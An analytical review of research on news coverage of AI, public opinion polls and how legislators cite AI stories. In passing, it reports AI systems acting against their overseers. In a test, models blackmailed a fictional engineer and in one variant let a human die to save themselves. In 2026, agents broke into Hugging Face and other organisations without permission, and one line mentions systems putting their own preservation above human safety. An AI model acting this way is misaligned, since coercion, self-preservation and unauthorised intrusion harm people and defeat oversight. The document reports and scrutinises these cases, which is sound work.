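Content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results, is a better guide to what newspapers normally publish about AI than the most famous stories. The stories about secret languages, a rogue drone and blackmail are a poor guide because they became famous for being unusual. Content analyses have described AI coverage both as largely positive and as cautious.

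### Three decades of mostly favourable coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They pulled out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and to mark any hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or lost jobs.

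Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, including after coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009. But some specific worries became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. That increase is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers labeling an article saw it. When they checked that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

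Fast and Horvitz's title refers to "public perception," but they measured coverage in one newspaper and used it as a stand-in for public opinion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, presents their study as evidence of a shift from largely optimistic coverage in earlier decades to more critical reporting in recent years. But Fast and Horvitz had found that the optimism persisted alongside the new worries. This small exaggeration came from an academic review rather than a journalist.

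For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen followed six mainstream British outlets for eight months and tied nearly 60% of their articles on AI to the industry's own news. They concluded that the outlets often presented AI as a competent solution to public problems and said little about disputes over its effects. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones more about ethics and discrimination.

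In a review that Nielsen cites, Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors found that most of the 30 studies they examined reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". This is the best support for the view that the press portrays AI too favorably, though most of the research predates ChatGPT.

### More cautious coverage in the 2020s

Vicsek and colleagues studied newspaper coverage from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. They found that 46% gave more weight to AI's benefits and 37% to its drawbacks, but the three newspapers differed a good deal.

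| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |

Nearly half the sample came from The Wall Street Journal, which is aimed mainly at business readers. If each newspaper were weighted equally, benefits would lead costs by only 42% to 40%.

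Few of the drawbacks the articles mentioned involved danger. The most common, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About 9% mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass job losses. Complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions. This critical coverage could easily make readers less afraid of AI, because a system that fails at simple tasks does not look ready to take over.

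João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI over a longer period, from June 2020 to September 2023, in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's announcement of their results, the three newspapers tended to present AI as inevitable but its future course as uncertain. All three often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. Magalhães sees less hype in this coverage than critics allege, but thinks presenting AI as inevitable still served the interests of big technology companies.

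Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to identify the moral of each article, reduce it to a few keywords and classify the tone as positive, negative or neutral. The North American morals leaned towards risk, scepticism and greed, and those from other regions towards progress and cooperation. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere.

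Piper and Pearman then looked at 4,000 articles that their search had returned but that were not mainly about AI. Of the North American articles, 41% were negative, so American and Canadian newspapers seem slightly less negative about AI than about other topics. Adjusting for this general negativity reduced the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15 percentage points to 5.

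The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the published prompts contain a question about how the article represents AI, and it is unclear how a model answers it when the article is about something else. Second, the list of cautionary keywords includes "trust", "safety" and "responsibility", so an article praising a company for its safe product could count as cautious.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which AI risks the news covers. They collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in six countries, and used a language model to sort the harms into the categories of a risk list from MIT. Social, economic and environmental harms got the most coverage overall. In the United States, left-leaning sites concentrated on those harms, while right-leaning sites wrote most about criminals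 and others who misuse AI. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free sites.

### Why the descriptions differ

Studies of AI coverage disagree partly because they cover different periods. Vicsek and colleagues found very few articles on AI in three newspapers from 2010 to 2015, then a rise to a peak in 2019, a dip, and a surge in 2023 after ChatGPT. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk was also low before 2016 and has been persistently higher since. A review that relies mainly on older studies will mostly describe articles about new products.

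The New York Times's coverage of AI looks optimistic in the study by Fast and Horvitz and slightly negative in the one by Vicsek and colleagues. Some of this difference probably comes from the studies' coding rules, though the coverage may also have become more negative over time. Fast and Horvitz measured attitudes to AI's future, whereas Vicsek and colleagues counted any present drawback, including clumsy software. Vicsek and colleagues also found that articles about the future were more favourable than those about the present.

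"Positive" and "cautious" can describe the same data. Vicsek and colleagues describe the newspaper coverage they studied as cautious, although benefits were more prominent in it than costs, because they were looking for hype and found little. Nielsen calls coverage uncritical because journalists often repeat what companies claim. Coverage can be both cautious and uncritical, as when a newspaper repeats a company's claim about a modest product in a modest tone.

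The studies that coded what articles said about AI stop in October 2024 or earlier, except the one on The Wall Street Journal's coverage of AI risk, which runs to the end of 2025. None covers Moltbook or the attack on Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether stories about AI escaping human control became a large part of the news in 2026.

### Counting reports of harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a more current count in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 18,935 incidents and hazards by November 2026. The monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models pick out reports of AI incidents, which caused harm, and AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. According to the site, incidents seem to be getting more attention, but "they've actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

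The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes gained a larger share of the coverage over time, some lost share, and others came and went. These trends are a useful record of media attention, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is or how frightening the stories were.

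One reason is that the categories are very broad. The entries for 9 and 10 November 2026 include a law professor whose AI assistant deleted his lecture notes, which he later recovered, and a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years. Another is about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has used its current system of language models since November 2024, and staff are still reclassifying older reports, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A rise or fall in its counts across that date may come from the new system. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles on a long-running story can be counted as a separate event. The OECD's description also gives two different daily averages, around 10 and around 30 incidents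 and hazards.

The OECD also does not verify the news it collects, so an exaggerated report can enter the count as easily as an accurate one, as happened with the blackmail test.

A separate project, the AI Incident Database, collects reports through human editors. In its roundup for May to July 2026, it warned that clusters in the data partly reflect what its editors chose to research (AI Incident Database, 2026). For example, the roundup contained many reports from Kosovo because one editor had looked into manipulated media around an election there.

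### What Americans tell pollsters

The longest consistent series on public concern comes from the United States. Pew Research Center asks a random sample of adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table lists the results from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) alongside some of the events between surveys.

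| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Since the previous survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Release of ChatGPT |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Surge in AI coverage; the drone story |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | The blackmail headlines |
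| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Moltbook |

Almost all the growth in concern happened within eight months in 2023. Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech, which may have sounded harmless, but Pew used its present wording in both December 2022 and summer 2023, so a change in wording cannot explain the growth. The share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell by five, so people with mixed feelings account for much of the shift.

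People's specific worries about AI can change even when their overall concern does not. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, while overall concern hardly changed.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026), of the research site Our World in Data, checked whether the balance of opinion on AI depends on how pollsters phrase the question. Roser compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents, excluding polls of volunteers who sign up online. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied a lot. In Pew's survey, only 9% were mainly positive, because 37% took the middle option. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% expected more good and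 55% more harm.

Pollsters asked about more extreme risks in the autumn of 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The combined figure of 73% made the headline. But the question asks only about concern over a possibility, which someone who picks "somewhat" may think remote, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

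The same poll asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous agents doing it. Loss of control is thus a serious worry for many, but stories about runaway machines bear only on the fear that fewer people put first.

Other polls from those weeks had similar results. An AP-NORC poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, and that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the exact share. Few people wanted to give up on the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that would slow development but not stop it, and is hopeful about scientific advances. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down, and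 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

### AI experts and the public

Pew has also asked AI experts its question about concern and excitement. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares Pew's August 2024 survey of the public with answers from about 1,000 Americans who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Among these experts, 15% were more concerned than excited and 47% more excited than concerned. Among the public, the figures were 51% and 11%.

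One explanation for experts' greater optimism about AI is that they can see through exaggerated stories that mislead other people. That would be consistent with coverage having a large effect on public opinion, but there are other explanations. People who expect a technology to do good are more likely to make a career of it, and many of the experts earn their living from AI. Translators and illustrators might also predict AI's effects on their own work more accurately than AI researchers can.

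The gap also does not show which group is right about losing control of advanced systems, since the question was about daily life. The experts answered in 2024, well before agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Does frightening coverage go with more fear?

Concern about AI and coverage of AI rose together in 2023, as one would expect if news made people worry. Coverage and attitudes also vary together across groups. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites European survey data linking differences in how the media frame AI to differences in public attitudes. In the United States, the two newspapers with the most critical coverage in 2021 and 2022 lean left, and Pew's 2026 survey found that 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49% of Republicans. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026),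 where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

In a 2017 study by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, about 26% of a national sample of Americans reported a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. This fear was related to their exposure to science fiction and their demographic background. Because the study concerns fiction, it does not show whether exposure to news is also related to fear.

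A correlation between reading about AI's dangers and worrying about AI is weak evidence that coverage causes fear, because worried people may seek out worrying news. Suppose half of 1,000 people worry about AI, and articles about its dangers change nobody's mind. If 60% of the worried and 20% of the others read such articles, there will be 400 readers, 300 of them worried, and 600 non-readers, 200 of them worried. A survey would then find that 75% of readers and 33% of non-readers worry about AI, even though the articles had no effect.

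The party gap has the same problem. People tend to choose newspapers that suit their politics, and they also hear about AI from politicians and friends. If reading a left-leaning newspaper were the main cause, the gap should also have opened sooner. Pew's title for its 2026 results describes Democrats as "now" more worried than Republicans, which suggests that the gap is fairly new, but the newspapers already differed four years earlier.

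Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because countries differ in more than their AI coverage. Piper and Pearman found that North American outlets are gloomier than Chinese, Indian or Middle Eastern ones about most topics. If Americans are also more worried about AI, this may reflect a generally gloomier press, stricter controls on the press elsewhere, or different hopes for what AI will do for the economy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a Chinese study that found almost no discussion of risk in state-aligned media. If polls find little concern in China, that coverage might be the reason, or people might be answering cautiously.

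Changes in public opinion over time are hard to interpret because AI itself was changing. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, many people tried a chatbot for the first time and saw that it could write passable essays. They might have become uneasy about their jobs or their children's homework without reading any news about AI. Prominent researchers and company heads also issued real warnings in spring 2023. The press reported all of this along with some exaggerated claims, and researchers cannot tell from a national survey which of these influenced respondents.

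### Surveys before and after a big story

Surveys taken before and after a story give a somewhat better test of its effect. Pew's June 2025 survey began less than three weeks after the first headlines about the blackmail test. Concern was 50%, compared with 51% ten months earlier, which suggests that the headlines did not frighten a large part of the public. Each survey had more than 5,000 respondents, so the difference is uncertain by about two points, and concern could have risen by about one point at most. It rose to 52% over the next year, which included the Moltbook story, but that rise could be due to chance or to the many other events of that year.

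Neither story had a visible effect on overall concern, but either could have had a smaller or more specific one. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so someone could have become much more afraid that AI systems will resist shutdown without changing their answer. Most people also probably never saw the stories, so even a strong effect on readers would barely change the national average. If 10% of adults read about the blackmail test and a fifth of those became more concerned than excited, the national figure would rise by only two points.

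The Hugging Face attack was a far more serious event, and Quinnipiac ran polls before and after it. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. The first poll had 1,397 respondents. If the second was of similar size, the difference is uncertain by about four points, or somewhat more after weighting, so a large rise is unlikely. But YouGov reported in September that concerns were "rising quickly". Both could be right, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, while YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are. YouGov also surveys people who sign up to take surveys, a kind of sample Roser left out.

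Six months is a long gap for such a comparison, because companies, politicians and journalists said a great deal about AI in that time. A sharper test would use a survey already under way when a story broke, and compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after. People's choice of news would not determine which group they were in, and AI itself would hardly have changed in between. People who answer surveys promptly may differ from those who need reminders, so researchers would have to check that the two groups were otherwise alike. No one appears to have published such a comparison for an exaggerated AI story.

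## What reaches policymakers

A survey cannot show which story made a respondent worry about AI. Legislators are easier to study in this respect, because they often explain their views in public and clerks write down what they say. An AI story can leave evidence of three strengths in these records:

- An official mentioned the story, which shows that it reached them.
- An official gave the story as a reason for a measure. They evidently expected it to persuade others, though they may have wanted the measure anyway.
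- The text of a measure changed because of the story. To show this, a researcher needs a draft from before the story, a draft from after it and some record that connects the two.

The records probably understate the influence of headlines, because a politician who began to worry about AI after reading a tabloid will sound more credible quoting a Nobel laureate. Interviews might avoid this problem, but there seems to be no published study in which researchers asked legislators or their staff where their beliefs about AI come from.

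### Musk's warning to the governors

Fast Company published its article on Facebook's bots on 14 July 2017. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and called for swift government intervention, according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017).

Musk had been giving such warnings for years and gave a different basis for this one, though the timing is suggestive. In *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript on the law and technology blog e-Discovery Team, Musk cites his exposure to "the most cutting edge AI" and predicts that people won't know how to react until they see "robots going down the street killing people". This was a forecast about hypothetical robots, with no research result to compare it with, so it doesn't count as an exaggeration in the sense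 used for the chatbot headlines. Musk wanted rules before any disaster, and BOOM quotes him as saying that "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late".

Any influence probably ran from Musk's speech to the chatbot story. The speech started his quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg, which journalists used to make the chatbots seem more important. On 4 August, days after the chatbot headlines, Fortune (2017) reported that Musk had added "a dose of pragmatism" to his warnings. It is unclear whether any governor acted on the speech.

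### The House of Lords on sensational coverage

The House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, two weeks after Facebook announced its bargaining programs. The committee was at work when the shutdown headlines appeared, and it took evidence on how the press covers AI. It published its findings in *AI in the UK* (2018).

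Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times told the committee that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. Many AI researchers complained that Hollywood and inaccurate reporting had frightened the public and drawn attention to remote threats such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They feared that AI would meet the same hostility as genetically modified crops had in the 1990s and 2000s. These researchers had an interest in better publicity, and other witnesses partly blamed researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter complained of "utter puff" in the media but asked why AI researchers weren't working with journalists to get better stories published. He spoke at the committee's final evidence session, which UK Parliament's *What do the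 public need to know about AI?* (2017) announced as a session on public narratives.

The committee did not name the Google or Facebook story in its pages on media coverage. It concluded that coverage "occasionally can be sensationalist" and that the government should not interfere with reporting or try to promote an entirely positive view of AI. In the summary, it described many hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality" and the real risks as "far more mundane". It also advised against AI-specific regulation at that stage.

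The committee's stated reason for advising against regulation was that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. Others had reached similar conclusions before the chatbot headlines. A House of Commons committee had decided in October 2016 that it was too soon for specific rules, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had argued in April 2017 for leaving regulation to each sector. Complaints about sensational stories may have made it easier to set superintelligence aside, but the committee did not give them as a reason for its advice.

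In *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), the UK government repeated the finding on sensational coverage and promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI". It also promised to consult experts and to build public trust through new institutions, but it had already announced plans for new AI institutions in November 2017. The complaint about exaggerated stories reached an official document, but apparently changed little except the government's aims for public communication.

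One member of the committee later described the background to its work in *AI*, an article for SCL, a society of technology lawyers. The member wrote that "Barely a day goes by without a piece in the media" on AI, then quoted warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Famous people's opinions seem to have made a stronger impression than stories about particular experiments.

### The drone story

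The false drone story of 2023 started with an official, Colonel Hamilton of the US Air Force, who withdrew it within a day. On 8 June, a week after the headlines, Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser and a director of the arms maker BAE Systems, gave evidence on autonomous weapons to another Lords committee. According to the transcript (House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023), he mentioned "quite a lot of reporting" in the past few days about keeping control of autonomous systems. He may have been referring to the drone story, but he did not name it in that answer. The reporting could also have been about the heads of AI companies, who had just signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

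Sedwill drew a sensible lesson, asking how armed forces could make sure such weapons follow their rules of engagement. He also warned it was easy to get caught up in the world of *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Another witness, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, told the committee that AI is "not pixie dust" and that the armed forces had used autonomous torpedoes since the 19th century.

### The blackmail test

The best-documented case is Anthropic's blackmail test, in which models threatened a fictional employee. Several officials have cited it. Three of the accounts in the table come from a hearing on competition with China held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The fourth comes from a UK parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2026).

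| Date | Speaker | Words | What the account left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 June 2025 | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | "In some scenarios, Claude attempted to blackmail the executive" | How often it happened |
| 25 June 2025 | Neal Dunn, Republican | "Claude attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" | That the engineer was fictional, and how often it happened |
| 25 June 2025 | Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | "Alex chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human" | That the human was fictional, and how often it happened |
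| 8 January 2026 | Lord Goldsmith, Conservative | "attempted to blackmail its managing engineer" | That the engineer was fictional, and how often it happened |

All four speakers called the test an experiment, and Dunn stressed this, so their accounts were more careful than some of the headlines. But a listener could still have pictured a real Anthropic engineer receiving a threat, a mistake some news reports had also encouraged.

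Krishnamoorthi was describing the variant with the cancelled emergency alert. When he asked Clark whether Alex had in effect killed the human, Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models in "edge-case scenarios" and that they "sometimes" take such actions. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark said, "Correct". The transcript includes Clark's caveat, but anyone who quotes only the question and the final answer will leave it out.

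Dunn had read about the test in Clark's newsletter, so the account reached him directly from the company, not through the press. He asked Clark whether he should be worried, and Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it openly. That isn't very reassuring, since publishing a failure doesn't fix it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for months and then another. Clark said this kind of hidden behaviour is very hard to detect, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".

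In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) also cited the test as a reason for Congress to fund federal testing of risks "like the blackmail example" at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models. He gave the necessary caveat that the test was an "extreme experimental situation" whose results nobody had yet seen in the real world. But he added, of such risks, that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The test doesn't support this claim. In Anthropic's main scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, and Clark was also asking for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

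Goldsmith also gave the story as a reason to ban superintelligence until people know how to control it, calling the test a "glimpse of what losing control looks like". But Lord Fairfax had already called for a ban when opening the debate, without mentioning the test.

In his opening statement at the June hearing, before he asked about Alex, Krishnamoorthi announced a planned bill, the AGI Safety Act. It would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Just before the announcement, he showed a clip from *The Matrix* and mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". This may be the clearest case of a politician using a dramatic story to promote a bill, but the clip was openly fiction and the bill was already in preparation.

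One claim grew stronger in Congress. Minutes after Krishnamoorthi's remark about the bunker, a witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, referred back to it and spoke of architects of AI systems who "are purchasing remote bunkers". Beall may also have had other reports in mind.

The other claim made AI look safer. In written questions published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Representative Haley Stevens contrasted DeepSeek's model, which answered dangerous questions about biological weapons, with American models like Claude that "consistently refuse those same requests". The figures in Clark's written testimony contradict this. The updated DeepSeek model refused 4 of 24 such questions, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12, or about half. Stevens could have made the claim without press coverage.

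### The agent incidents of 2026

Officials responded to real incidents with more specific demands. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had reached the internet without permission and broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Representative Lori Trahan responded the same day. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote in a post quoted by CFO Dive. She called for hearings and cited the incidents as a reason to advance the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill that would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

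House Democrats released letters to Anthropic and OpenAI on 10 August, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In the letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they asked for hearings, an investigation and federal guardrails. They attributed the facts, including which models were involved, to Anthropic's disclosure and did not exaggerate them with talk of revolt or secret languages.

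The legislators' main complaint was that they had too little information. In a second letter, sent after Anthropic replied, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) objected to the company's assurance that its product safeguards would have prevented the incidents, calling it an "assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld its logs. The concern here is that a company might understate an incident's severity, and outsiders could not check this by comparing a headline with a published paper.

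President Trump's administration said very little in public about the agents, and Trump accused lawmakers of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business". In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*), arguing that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The stated basis for the suit was a real incident, though a lawsuit does not change any rule.

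In early December, the AI policy publication Transformer (2026) described three major congressional proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. One, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for harm to third parties from actions their models took that the developers did not intend. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description closely, but this does not show that the incident led to the clause.

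No enacted or proposed measure can be traced to an exaggerated story about an AI result. The closest case may be the early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which focused on mass emotional manipulation. But the exaggeration there concerned a whole class of products and does not appear to have been caused by a single false report.

### Other sources of official belief

The Lords debate of January 2026 gives some idea of what legislators cite when they are worried about AI. Thirteen people spoke, including the minister. Five cited a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control, partly because the question for debate quoted it. Two quoted the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of leading AI companies had signed, and a third referred to it. Only Goldsmith described the blackmail test, though Lord Clement-Jones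 mentioned experiments in which systems had put their own preservation above human safety.

Campaigners also had an influence. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for help in preparing the speech. Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. She had also read in the Guardian that Anthropic's chief scientist feared losing control of AI that can improve itself. The newspaper was passing on a company's warning, and nothing suggests that it exaggerated. Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, on the need to consider financial and mental health risks.

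The minister, Lord Leong, relied more on the government's own testing. He said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and that the MI5 warning was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios". Such a body gives ministers evidence that doesn't depend on company announcements or news reports. Its researchers can also challenge exaggerated claims, since Summerfield and colleagues, who criticised the research on scheming, worked there.

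Two American legislators have also suggested that expert testimony can add to fears about AI. Opening a US Senate hearing in 2023 or 2024, a senator told the witnesses that people were fixed on a science-fiction image of AI out of control. These "nightmares are reinforced, in a way, by the testimony", the senator added, while calling the witnesses' views "objective" and "fact-based". At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Johnson agreed that members might have become "numb" to headlines about AI's dangers, but suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". If this one politician's guess about colleagues is right, legislators may discount alarming headlines, as the cry-wolf argument predicts, and still take a warning seriously when a witness gives it in person.

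These sources have their own interests. Campaigners choose the most worrying evidence, and a company can describe a test accurately but draw a convenient conclusion from it, as Clark did about China. Headlines may also influence legislators indirectly, by affecting which subjects they ask witnesses about. Transcripts would show little of this influence, because legislators rarely explain what prompted their questions.

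### Bad rules and late rules

Some critics say exaggerated fear leads to bad regulation. At the June 2025 hearing, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, warned Congress against "taking counsel of our fears" and slowing down so much that China overtakes the United States. According to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, OpenAI's Sam Altman made a related argument in Trump's second term, telling senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. The commentary contrasts this with his earlier warnings about AI risk and speculates that he was representing his business and adapting to a changed political mood.

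Alarm can produce rules, as it did after the accident at Three Mile Island. Beall thought nuclear regulators were too lax at first and then overcorrected after an accident. He argued that sensible federal rules now could prevent an overreaction later, and Clark made the same argument about AI accidents. Mahnken did not oppose all regulation either, and called it a mistake to let the free market rule. None of them named an AI rule that a false or exaggerated story had produced.

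The opposite complaint is that officials dismiss real warnings as hype and act too late. In April 2018, the day after the Lords committee published its findings, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) criticised the committee for setting superintelligence aside. The think tank asked sarcastically what sort of "fantasist" would fear such machines, then mentioned Hawking. Others have found recent debates more encouraging. The June 2025 congressional hearing included a clip from *The Matrix*, but Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called it the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence that Congress had ever held.

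Some of the people involved in the 2018 inquiry now want stronger rules. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee that advised against AI-specific regulation, said in the 2026 debate that voluntary approaches were failing and asked for binding legislation before superintelligence arrives. The committee had cited written evidence from Baroness Harding, among others, when it described fears of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. In 2026 she described fears of losing control of AI as "very real" and proposed an inquiry modelled on the Warnock committee of the 1980s, whose 14-day limit on human embryo research has lasted for 40 years.

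AI had changed a great deal in eight years, so their change of position doesn't show that the earlier advice was wrong. There is also little sign that ministers have delayed legislation because they think the warnings exaggerated. Leong gave other reasons, such as the difficulty of covering every use of AI in one bill and the danger of "overcorrecting against innovation". Baroness Bennett complained of "a great deal of hype" about human-level AI, but she warned instead about relying on AI systems that stop working when the power fails.
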